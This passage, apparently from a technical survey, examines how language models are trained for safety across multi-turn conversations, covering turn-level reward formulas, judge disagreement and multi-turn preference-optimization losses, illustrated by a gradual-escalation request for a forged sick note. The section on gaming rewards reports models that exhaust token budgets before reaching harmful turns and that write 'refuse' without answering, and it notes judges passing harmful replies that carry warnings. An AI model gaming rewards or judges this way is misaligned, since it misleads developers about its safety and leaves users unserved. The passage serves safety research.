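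CSRM does not fully follow the written policy. When the policy prohibited a category of content, CSRM flagged 84% of the conversations that violated that category. The rate fell by only 12.5 points when Jiang and colleagues deleted the category, but by 71 points when they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. A developer who wants to permit some kind of content therefore has to say so in the policy.

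A model that scores the last reply can score a whole conversation by running once per turn, each time on the conversation up to that point. For five turns of 300 tokens (pieces of words) each, it processes 4,500 tokens in total, three times the length of the conversation. This gives the developer a score for every turn, which one of the formulas above must combine into a single reward.

A judge that reads the whole conversation at once uses less compute and can take the ending into account, but it may miss a harmful turn or give it too little weight. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 24,000 spoken dialogues. They took 100 safe dialogues of three to ten turns and had GPT-4o make one turn at a time unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. Judges then gave each dialogue a single safety score from 0 to 1. In a sample of 160 dialogues, five human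 raters recognized 97% of the unsafe ones but also flagged 15% of the safe ones.

Llama-3.1-8B, given accurate transcripts, was best at separating safe from unsafe dialogues. Its average score fell by 0.457 when a dialogue contained an unsafe turn, even at the severity level where the drop was smallest. But the drop differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. Qwen2-Audio's scores, also from transcripts, depended far less on position (0.029), but they fell by only 0.229. These judges are small, and the harm they scored was in what speakers said to each other, so a stronger judge scoring a chatbot's replies might do better.

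If a reward has this flaw, the same harmful reply lowers it more at one turn than at another, and training will push harmful help toward the turns where the penalty is smaller. Ivry and Watanabe suggest scoring turn by turn when stable scores matter. A developer who prefers a single score for the whole conversation can at least measure the problem in the same way, by placing the same harmful reply at different turns in otherwise safe conversations.

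### Scoring every turn of a dialogue with images

In *AM3Safety* (renamed TAD-Align in a later version), Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images as well as text, scoring each turn in the context of the whole dialogue. The judge, the 78-billion-parameter model InternVL3, gave each reply a helpfulness score from 0 to 3 and a harmlessness score from −3 to 3.

| Harmlessness | What the reply does |
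|---|---|
| −3 | Is extremely harmful in itself |
| −2 | Has no harmful words, but conveys harmful content in the context of the conversation |
| −1 | Has no harmful words, but may prompt the user to raise harmful topics |
| 0 | Refuses without explanation, or offers nothing meaningful |
| 1 | Gives a minimal reason for avoiding harm and tries to guide the user |
| 2 | Reasons about the harm and discourages it |
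| 3 | Gives full, empathetic and convincing reasons against the harm |

The score of −2 matters most for gradual escalation, because it covers replies like the fifth one in the sick note conversation. A bare refusal earns 0 for both harmlessness and helpfulness. If it earned the top mark for harmlessness, a model could score nearly the maximum by refusing everything. A bare refusal still scores better than harmful help, but an explained refusal scores higher, and one that suggests an alternative also earns a point for helpfulness.

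The scale has no obvious place for a good answer to an innocent question. Every positive score requires reasons against harm or some effort to avoid it, but a soup recipe contains no harm to discourage. The judge has to score the recipe without clear guidance, and a model trained on those scores could learn to attach warnings to recipes.

Zhu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on about 500 single questions with images. The 300 harmful questions were paired with a refusal and an explanation, and the 200 about health or finance were paired with standard replies that referred the user to a professional. Without this stage, the model tended to answer even when it had identified the user's intent as harmful.

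For the second stage, they used 7,000 of the 11,270 dialogues they had generated by having InternVL3 play a user with harmful aims. The dialogues average four turns and 1.5 images. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several attempts at the same task (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

To get from turn scores to one reward, Zhu and colleagues gave more weight to turns at which the eight attempts differed in safety. With $s_t$ and $b_t$ for the harmlessness and helpfulness scores at turn $t$, the reward is

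$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(\beta\, b_t + s_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of helpfulness. $U_t$ is the variance of $s_t$ across the eight attempts, plus a penalty if their average falls below a threshold. The penalty keeps the weight high at turns where all eight attempts are unsafe, since these have a variance of zero.

The exponential can make this weighting very uneven. Suppose that at one turn of five, half the attempts score 2 and half score −2, while at the other four turns every attempt scores 1. The variance is 4 at the first of these turns and 0 at the others, so the turn with mixed scores gets $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or 93%, of the weight even before any penalty. In a case like this, the reward is close to the score of that single turn, although it is formally an average over the dialogue.

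Zhu and colleagues compared this weighting with equal weights and with the worst-turn rule, which uses the minimum safety score. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SafeMT, a test of dialogues with images. The win rates come from GPT-4o's comparisons of each trained model's replies with the untrained model's.

| Turn weighting | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Attack success rate |
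|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| Equal weights | 27.4 | 53.5 | 29.5 |
| Worst turn | 52.0 | 52.6 | 10.4 |
| Variance-based | 63.2 | 58.2 | 28.1 |

Zhu and colleagues prefer the variance-based weights because they give the best win rates. A developer worried mainly about gradual escalation could reasonably base the reward on the worst turn instead, which left barely a third as many successful attacks and kept the model at least as helpful as before training.

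The two safety measures disagree because they treat refusals differently. The attack success rate counts a bare refusal as safe, but the instructions used for the win rates score it 0 for harmlessness, as in training. The win rates therefore partly measure how well a model has learned the style that training rewarded, so the attack success rate is the more independent check.

On a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the method cut the attack success rate from 49.0% to 38.4% and won 82% of the comparisons on helpfulness. Training the same model instead on SPA-VL, an existing set of single questions with images, cut the attack success rate more, to 32.3%, but won 48% of the helpfulness comparisons.

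### Weighing safety against helpfulness

Zhu and colleagues combine the two aims in the simplest way, with a weighted sum, and the weight $\beta$ determines which reply gets the highest reward. The next table gives the rewards for a detailed harmful answer ($s=-3$, $b=3$), a bare refusal ($s=0$, $b=0$) and an explained refusal that suggests an alternative ($s=2$, $b=1$), followed by the measured results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

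| Weight $\beta$ | Harmful answer | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Attack success rate | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 30.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.1 | −2.7 | 0 | 2.1 | 28.1 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 29.9 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

When the weight is above 2.5, the harmful answer gets a higher reward than the explained refusal. Training with a weight of 10 should therefore have produced an unsafe model, but the model's attack success rate was the same as with a weight of 0, and it was not especially helpful. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded helpfulness alone, the attack success rate was 49.1%, about the same as before training.

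Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results at weights of 1 and 10 to too much emphasis on helpfulness, which they say undermines safety and disrupts what the model learned in the refusal stage. But the attack success rate hardly changes between weights of 0 and 10, which does not fit that explanation. Perhaps the refusal stage largely determined the outcome of these runs, and only the model trained at 0.1 learned much afterwards. The experiment shows that the choice of weight can greatly affect helpfulness, but it is weak evidence that 0.1 is the right value.

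Jiang and colleagues instead compute the reward by multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score. A reply that scores zero on either gets no reward, so the model isn't rewarded for useless refusals or for helping with crimes. When both scores are above zero, however, a reply that is half as safe but twice as helpful as another gets the same reward. A reply that scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets 0.54, three times the reward for scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

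Their results fit this arithmetic. They trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning under five safety policies, once with safety scores from CSRM and once with scores from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Under all five, training with CSRM gave the better combination of safety and helpfulness, but training with Llama gave the safer model. Under a policy for a language-learning service, the model trained with CSRM scored 0.83 on safety and 4.7 on helpfulness, while the one trained with Llama scored 0.93 and 3.0. These experiments show how the product behaves as a reward on single prompts, but not over a conversation.

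A third option is to maximize helpfulness subject to a minimum level of safety. Zhu and colleagues start with this formulation, then replace the minimum with the weighted sum. Their minimum applies to average safety over the dialogue, so a conversation with harmlessness scores of 2, 2, −3, 2 and 2 could meet it with an average of 1, despite the third turn. A minimum applied to the worst turn would rule out that conversation.

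### How models game these rewards

Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns the reward, including behaviour that the developer never considered. Ma and colleagues describe two such cases.

In the first, the model had a fixed number of tokens for the whole conversation. It learned to use them up on very long replies to the easy early turns, so the harder later turns got a truncated reply or none at all. A model that never reaches the harmful request cannot give harmful help, so a judge of harm has little to penalize.

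Ma and colleagues capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, so that a long answer at turn one no longer takes space from turn five. They also kept a total limit of 12,288 tokens for conversations of up to seven turns. Six maximum-length replies use up exactly that total, so in principle a model could still run out of tokens before a seventh turn.

The second case arises with a version of their reward that needs no judge. Each training conversation comes from a goal known to be harmful or harmless, and a rule rewards the model for writing the decision "refuse" at the last turn of a harmful conversation or "comply" at the last turn of a harmless one. In a harmful conversation, the model can therefore collect the full reward by writing "refuse" and never answering the user.

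Ma and colleagues closed this loophole with a completeness guard, which gives the model the reward only if its decision is right and a reply follows. The guard checks only that the reply isn't empty, so a model could in principle write "refuse" and then help anyway, or write "comply" and produce a useless sentence.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not checking the content. When they forced the decision "refuse" on 104 harmful requests, every reply was safe, even before training. And outside judges who read only the replies did not rate the trained models as less safe, as they would have if the models were contradicting their own decisions. This is good evidence that replies labelled "refuse" are not harmful. It doesn't show how useful the replies labelled "comply" are, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

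### When judges disagree

Ma and colleagues tested how much the verdict on a conversation depends on the choice of judge. They collected seven verdicts on each of 3,738 conversations with one of their trained models, six from outside judges and one from the model's own decision to comply or refuse. They measured agreement with the φ coefficient, which is 1 when two sources always agree and 0 when their verdicts are unrelated. Every pair agreed more often than chance, but only moderately, and the model's decision agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

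Part of the disagreement comes from the judges' different thresholds for flagging a conversation. Ma and colleagues' reported safe rates imply that StrongREJECT, one of the judges, flagged about 14% of these conversations and Llama Guard 3 about 2%, so the two disagree on at least 11% of them. Even if StrongREJECT flagged every conversation that Llama Guard flagged, φ could not exceed 0.39.

The effect on headline results is large. The next table shows the share of 1,400 conversations from the CoSafe test that each judge rated safe, for Qwen3-8B before and after training with the rule-based reward.

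| Judge | Safe before training (%) | Safe after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 31.5 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.9 | 89.2 |
| HarmBench-13B | 71.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.6 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

All six judges found an improvement, so the direction of the result is clear. But their ratings of the untrained model ranged from mostly unsafe to almost perfectly safe. If Llama Guard 3 had supplied the reward, the model would have had almost nothing left to learn from these conversations. The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Ivry and Watanabe found that rewording them changed a judge's sensitivity to unsafe content by up to 0.4, on a scale where the best judge reached 0.457.

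A reward can remain useful despite considerable random error. If a judge reverses its verdict with probability $e$, regardless of the reply, then a reply that is safe with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $e + (1-2e)p$. At $e = 0.1$, the difference in average reward between a safer and a less safe reply shrinks by a fifth, but the safer reply still receives more.

Systematic errors are worse because training reinforces replies that exploit them. The judges in the Red Queen experiments often passed harmful replies that came with a warning. A model rewarded by such a judge would learn to add warnings while keeping the harmful content.

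Ma and colleagues' data allow a rough check for this. In one version of their training, HarmBench-13B supplied the reward, although they describe it as held out from training. On conversations built from one set of harmful requests, HarmBench-13B rated the resulting Qwen3-8B model safe 97.9% of the time, while Qwen3Guard rated it safe only 74.4% of the time. For the model trained with the rule, which involved no judge, the figures were 98.8% and 90.1%. The first model's wider gap suggests that some of its improvement was specific to the judge used to train it. The corresponding Llama-3.1-8B model scored 98.6% and 94.0%, so the problem does not always appear.

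Testing with a judge that was not used in training is therefore a minimum. A developer can also reward a reply only if two dissimilar judges pass it, which makes the judges' errors harder to exploit. This is stricter than using either judge alone, so it will teach the model to refuse more unless training also penalizes needless refusals in harmless conversations. The rule-based reward needs no judge, but developers must know in advance which conversations are harmful. They know this for conversations they generated from a list of goals, but seldom for logs of real conversations.

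## Direct preference optimization over several turns

Once every conversation has a score, a developer can mark the better of two conversations and train on the pair with DPO, without reinforcement learning. But the one-turn loss of Rafailov and colleagues works only because two replies to the same request share a normalizing term, which cancels. Two conversations may share only their opening message, so by the second turn the model is responding to different histories, each with its own normalizing term, and these terms need not cancel.

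### What cancels over a whole conversation

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what still cancels. They assume that the developer wants the highest expected final score $G$, minus the usual penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which now applies at every turn. Let $V(h)$ be the best value of this that any model can expect from history $h$ onward. As in the one-turn loss, let $s_t$ measure how much more likely the reply at turn $t$ is than under the reference model:

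$$s_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Solving backward from the last turn gives, for the best model,

$$\beta s_T = G - V(h_T), \qquad \beta s_t = \mathbb{E}\,[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t] - V(h_t) \quad \text{for } t < T.$$

The best model therefore favours replies that improve its prospects. $V(h_t)$ plays the role of the normalizing term. Adding up the equations for all turns gives

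$$G = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t + V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,[V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t] \Big).$$

$V(h_1)$ depends only on the opening message, so it cancels between two conversations that begin the same way. The last sum is a residue, which measures how much better or worse the user's messages turned out than the model could have expected. If each message follows with certainty from the conversation so far, there are no surprises and the residue is zero. The sum then telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is the loss that Xiong and colleagues call M-DPO:

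$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t} s_t^{w} - \beta \sum_{t} s_t^{l}\Big)\Big],$$

where $w$ marks the preferred conversation and $l$ the rejected one. The published formula has the two swapped, which would train the model toward the worse conversation, but the derivation requires the order given here.

Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The interpreter always returns the same output for the same code, so the residual term was zero. They warn that the loss is biased when a person or another language model supplies the messages.

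How much this matters for safety depends on the score. Suppose that a forged sick note scores −1, any other ending scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After receiving a blank form, half the users leave and half ask for the forgery, which the reference model refuses 20% of the time. The best model almost always refuses, so a request for a forgery lowers $V$ by little more than the penalty for departing from the reference model. $V$ is 0 if the user leaves and about −0.16 if the user asks, so the residue is 0.08 in either direction, which is small compared with the difference of 1 between the scores for a forgery and a refusal.

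Now suppose that the score also gives 1 point for helping with a harmless last request, and that half the users make such a request instead of leaving. $V$ is about 1 for these users and still −0.16 for the forgers. Two conversations can differ by about 1.16 because of what the user wanted, and the loss attributes this difference to the model's replies. Rewarding helpfulness, a natural way to prevent over-refusal, makes the bias much larger here.

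Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate $V$, then adding the estimated residue to the loss as a margin for each pair. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that training on single scored outputs also requires learning this value, because there is no second output to cancel it against. Xiong and colleagues leave the multi-turn version to future work and note that it makes preference learning less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning.

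A developer can instead make the user predictable by using a fixed script or a simulated user that always picks its most likely next word. The residue is then zero, but the model only learns to deal with that particular user.

### Which replies receive gradient

Suppose a preference pair consists of two conversations that both start with a request for a blank sick note. In the preferred conversation, the model asks what the form is for and then explains how to get a real note. In the rejected one, it supplies the form and then adds false dates and a doctor's name. Last-reply DPO would instead take the history of the rejected conversation and compare the forged note with a refusal written for the same history.

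The table shows possible values partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the log-probability of a reply up or down.

| Reply | $s$ | Whole-conversation DPO | Last-reply DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, turn 1: asks what the form is for | 1 | +0.035 | none |
| Preferred, turn 2: explains how to get a real note | 2 | +0.035 | none |
| Rejected, turn 1: supplies the blank form | 1 | −0.035 | none |
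| Rejected, turn 2: completes the forgery | −4 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| Refusal written for the rejected history | 2 | none | +0.035 |

For whole conversations, the sums are 3 and −3, so the margin is $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. For the last replies, the values are 2 and −4, which gives the same margin. Both methods therefore scale the gradient by $\beta\,\sigma(-0.6)$, or about 0.035. Whole-conversation DPO makes the blank form less likely and the question more likely. Last-reply DPO uses the form only as context, so it doesn't directly make the form less likely.

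But the whole-conversation loss depends only on the sums. In the table, the form and the question have the same log-ratio, so the model has not yet learned to prefer the question. If the log-ratio of the forgery falls to −44, the margin rises to 4.6 and every push shrinks to about 0.001. In a reply of 300 tokens, the probability of each token has to drop by only about 14% on average for this to happen. Training can therefore nearly stop because the model has learned to avoid the forgery, even though it still supplies the form as readily as before.

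Replies that two conversations share receive no gradient, because they add the same amount to both sums. This is an advantage of branch pairs, which share their opening turns and then diverge. If two conversations diverge at the third turn, the loss acts only on the replies from that turn onward, whereas it would raise or lower the probability of every reply in two separately generated conversations.

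### Masking the user's messages

The sums include only the model's replies. The user writes the other messages, so their probabilities are the same whether the trained model or the reference model is replying, and they cancel. But training software treats a conversation as one string of tokens, and a language model can assign probabilities to the user's words as well as its own. The developer therefore has to mask the user's tokens, which means keeping them in the input as context but leaving them out of the loss. Xiong and colleagues do this by labeling them −100, which makes the software skip them.

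Without the mask on the user's messages, the model would also learn to assign them higher probability in preferred conversations and lower probability in rejected ones. In safety data, the rejected conversation may well contain the more incriminating requests, so the loss could fall considerably without any improvement in the model's replies.

Xiong and colleagues tested masking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. The models could run Python code and had up to six rounds to reach an answer. For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. They did this three times, each time with new problems and the latest model. The table shows accuracy in percent, with GSM8K first and MATH second.

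| Model | Before preference training | DPO without masking | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

With DPO, masking added 1.1 to 2.5 points in every case. Xiong and colleagues explain that badly written code can produce long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict them harms the model's reasoning.

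The labels came from the final answer alone. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a reward model that scores the full solution, but the experiments did not use one. Xiong and colleagues did remove some solutions that reached the right answer even though the last piece of code had failed. Safety data needs a similar filter for conversations in which the final refusal comes too late.

### Learning from unpaired conversations

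The last column of the table shows a multi-turn version of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses). KTO needs no pairs, only outputs labelled good or bad. With $S = \sum_t s_t$ for a whole conversation, and equal weight on both labels, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (S - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good conversation,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - S)\big) & \text{for a bad one.} \end{cases}$$

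The baseline $z_0$ is the average amount by which the model has drifted from the reference model over a conversation. Training pushes $S$ above the baseline for good conversations and below it for bad ones.

M-KTO could suit safety data, in which many goals yield no pairs. But $V(h_1)$ no longer cancels, and $z_0$ is the same for every opening message, so a conversation that starts with an alarming request has the same baseline as one that starts with a recipe request. M-KTO did about as well as M-DPO on three of the four mathematics models and slightly worse on the fourth.

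### DMPO: constraining how often situations occur

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty so that there is only one normalizing term. Their method, DMPO, uses the occupancy measure $d^{\pi}(h,a)$, which is how often a model reaches history $h$ and gives reply $a$. Each later turn counts less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. DMPO penalizes the model for changing these frequencies, while the ordinary penalty applies to the choice of reply at each history. If $r(h,a)$ is the reward for one reply, the best frequencies $d^{*}$ satisfy

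$$r(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{*}(h,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(h,a)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The frequencies of all history-reply pairs together sum to one, so the same $Z$ applies to every pair. In a conversation of $T$ turns, the $Z$ term is multiplied by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, so it doesn't fully cancel when two conversations differ in length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total reward by that sum, which makes the terms cancel.

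The probabilities of the user's messages also cancel from the ratio of frequencies. What remains for turn $t$ is the product of the model's probability ratios for all replies up to and including that turn. Adding up the turns gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \phi(t,T_w)\, s_t^{w} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \phi(t,T_l)\, s_t^{l}\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1} - \gamma^{T}}{1 - \gamma^{T}}.$$

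The first reply gets the most weight because it affects how often everything after it occurs. For a conversation of five turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the last turn gets only a fifth of the weight of the first. This weighting is a poor match for gradual escalation. In the five-turn sick note conversation, the model's answer about what a doctor's note contains would get the most weight and the forgery the least.

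Dividing by length also makes the loss assume that preferences depend on a weighted average over turns instead of a total, so a long harmless stretch can dilute one harmful reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best frequencies may be impossible to reach, because each history contains the previous one. A model cannot make a good fourth turn more common if that depends on what the user says after the third. DMPO therefore does not fully solve the problem of unpredictable users, and Shi and colleagues describe it as a good approximation.

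Researchers tested DMPO on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text form) and ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). The preferred runs came from experts and the rejected ones from a model fine-tuned on the expert runs. In one setting, the researchers kept rejected runs that contained repeated actions or meaningless words. In that setting, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, but by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference favored DPO, which scored 0.474 to DMPO's 0.433 with Llama-2 on familiar ALFWorld tasks.

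With those rejected runs removed, Llama-2 scored as follows. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization) is an earlier method that applies DPO to whole runs with equal weights, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
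| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from whole runs, and DMPO's weights made a clear difference only on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Shi and colleagues took the PPO scores from an earlier paper, so the table is only weak evidence that preference training beats reinforcement learning.

### SDPO: training on the part that went wrong

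Whole-conversation DPO also makes the good replies in a bad conversation less likely. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training only on a segment that starts with a mistake. They used SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two language models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation.

GPT-4o first finds the turn in a poor conversation where the model went wrong. The model then plays the conversation from that point five times, and the researchers keep the best version if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o picks the stretch of the new version that made it better, and the researchers take a stretch of the same length from the original. If the mistake is at turn $e$ and the segments have $k$ turns, the loss is

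$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1} \big(s_t^{w} - s_t^{l}\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Ma, Kong and colleagues start from the same occupancy measure as DMPO and argue that equal lengths make $Z$ cancel without normalization. That step is correct, but the rest of their derivation would give the replies in a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1, while the loss weights them equally. Xiong and colleagues' argument better supports equal weights. Both segments start from the same history, so $V(h_e)$ cancels, and the residue is zero if the other speaker is predictable. Cutting off the later turns requires the assumption that they would add no further difference between the two conversations.

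The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on conversations generated by GPT-4-turbo, then applied each method. SDPO used only 1,019 pairs. The table shows how well the model achieved its character's goal with different partners, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training | Itself | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| DPO on the mistaken turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
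| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

SDPO scored highest throughout, but its lead over ETO was only 0.11 to 0.15 when the partner was another model. The lead was larger when the model talked to itself, perhaps because the partner had improved too. Each score comes from a single test, and GPT-4o both graded the conversations and chose the mistakes and segments. When three of the researchers checked 40 pairs, they judged its choice of mistake correct in 27 on average, wrong in two and debatable in the rest.

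DPO on the mistaken turn widened the gap between the better and worse replies at that turn but barely changed the gap at later turns. This matters for gradual escalation because teaching the model to handle the blank form differently may do little to stop it from completing the forgery if a user leads up to that request in a different way.

The lengths of the segments strongly affected the results. With three turns from each conversation, the model scored 8.40 when talking to itself. With one rejected turn and three preferred turns, it scored 7.77, slightly worse than before training. With three rejected turns and one preferred turn, or five rejected and three preferred, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. Ma, Kong and colleagues blame the normalizing term. Another possible reason is that the loss lowers the probability of more text than it raises, so training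 can reduce the loss by making ordinary language unlikely.

Safety data could easily have this dangerous difference in length. If the model declines at turn three and the user leaves, the preferred conversation is shorter than the rejected one, which continues to a forgery at turn five. Cutting both to the same length after the branch is a simple precaution, but it may remove the most harmful reply from training. Adding a separate pair of replies for that turn would restore it to the training data.

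### Learning to decline when no tool fits

In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), Jung, Lee and colleagues taught models when to ask for missing information, use a software tool, or decline because no suitable tool was available. Declining for this reason resembles a refusal, although it has nothing to do with harm. The two conversations in each pair contain different user messages, which the researchers masked.

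Their loss adapts DMPO by dividing the weights by their sum, so that a longer conversation does not get more total weight. It also subtracts a fixed margin, which keeps the model learning from pairs that it already orders correctly. In pairs that teach the model to decline, the preferred conversation lasts one turn and the rejected one averages 2.3 turns. Training did not collapse, so rejected conversations can be longer than preferred ones without ruining the model, at least with this weighting.

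Declining is the right choice in 1,129 of the dataset's 16,794 pairs and the wrong choice in 5,303. This balance is a useful example for safety data.

On Llama-3-8B, the share of correct decisions to decline rose from 82.6% to 91.3%, and the share of correct questions about missing information rose from 63.9% to 91.7%. Correct tool use stayed at about 85%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred conversations also gave 91.3% for declining, but reduced correct tool use to 45.7%. The model seems to have learned when to ask or decline and when to go ahead from the contrast between preferred and rejected conversations.

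The evidence on declining is limited, though. The percentages fit a test of 23 requests, which would make the improvement an increase from 19 correct answers to 21. On the company's own 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 91.3% to 82.6%. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment once.

### No clear safety test yet

No published experiment appears to have tested M-DPO, M-KTO, DMPO or SDPO on harmful requests. The possible exception is *MTSA* (2025), which trains a model against an attacker over several rounds and describes its safety method as based on future rewards. Li and colleagues' survey classifies *MTSA* as safety-oriented preference optimization, separately from the multi-turn DPO methods.

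Other work on gradual escalation uses different losses. *Not All Turns Matter* applies ordinary DPO to pairs of replies that share a history, while Li and colleagues' TRACE method trains on single requests. Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning on whole dialogues in the *ShallowDefend* experiments. The results from shopping, negotiation and mathematics show that the multi-turn losses can work, but none of these tasks measures whether a model resists a user seeking harmful help, or how often it turns away users with no such aim.

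### When to choose this route over reinforcement learning

Multi-turn DPO best suits a developer who already has scored conversations and limited computing power. Training runs without new conversations, a judge or a simulated user. Xiong and colleagues could reproduce their main experiment, including three rounds of new data, in 24 to 48 hours with one eight-GPU machine for training and another for generating and testing solutions.

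Training on a fixed dataset loses some of the benefit. For Gemma-1.1, the first round of M-DPO provided 4.0 of the 6.4 points gained on GSM8K and 3.0 of the 5.1 points gained on MATH. The rest came from later rounds, which trained on new solutions from the improved model and used the latest version as the reference model. When Xiong and colleagues kept the original reference model throughout, the total gains were only 2.4 and 1.9 points. A safety developer may still prefer a fixed reference model, because it limits how far the trained model can drift in conversations unrelated to the training data.

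The choice of method also affects whether new data must be generated. M-DPO, M-KTO and DMPO can learn from existing logs, but SDPO has to continue conversations from the mistake, which requires something to play the user. Real logs avoid simulated users, but real users are unpredictable, which biases the M-DPO loss. Some of that error may average out over a large dataset, because the residue averages zero over the users who might have replied. Scripted conversations avoid this bias, but they contain no users who change their approach after a refusal.

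Whole-conversation training can also make a model worse, as it did in Horst and colleagues' game experiments. Xiong and colleagues saw their model's reasoning collapse after a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and settled on rates between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

A sensible first experiment would train one model with last-reply DPO, which has already reduced successful attacks on several models, and another with a multi-turn loss on branch pairs from the same conversations. Both need matching harmless conversations and a test with a user who adapts. If the multi-turn model is no safer at the same rate of over-refusal, the extra turns in the loss are not worth including. Reinforcement learning is a better option when the main problem is how users react to the model's new behaviour, since a fixed dataset does not contain those reactions.

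## Reinforcement learning on whole conversations

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed dataset with conversations that the model in training has just had.

### The training loop

Each round starts with a goal, which may be harmful, such as getting a forged sick note, or harmless, such as getting a sample form for a staff handbook. A second language model, the user model, receives the goal and writes an opening message. The model in training receives the message but not the goal, and replies. The two take turns until the user model gives up or the conversation reaches a set length, often five turns. A judge then scores the finished conversation. The training algorithm makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely and the replies in low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated model takes part in the next conversations.

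The policy gradient is the basic form of this update. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $G$ for the final score and $b$ for a baseline, such as the average score, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[(G - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The user's messages influence which histories come up, but their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the policy gradient. Unpredictable users therefore add noise to the gradient, but not the bias they introduce into the M-DPO loss. For example, if a user happens to lose interest after seeing the blank form, the conversation ends safely and the model becomes more likely to provide the form. Only conversations in which the user goes on to ask for the forgery can correct this.

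A good baseline reduces the noise. Traditionally, the baseline is a critic, a second network that estimates the expected score from each history. A critic as large as the model uses a lot of memory, and several recent methods don't use one.

### Covariate shift

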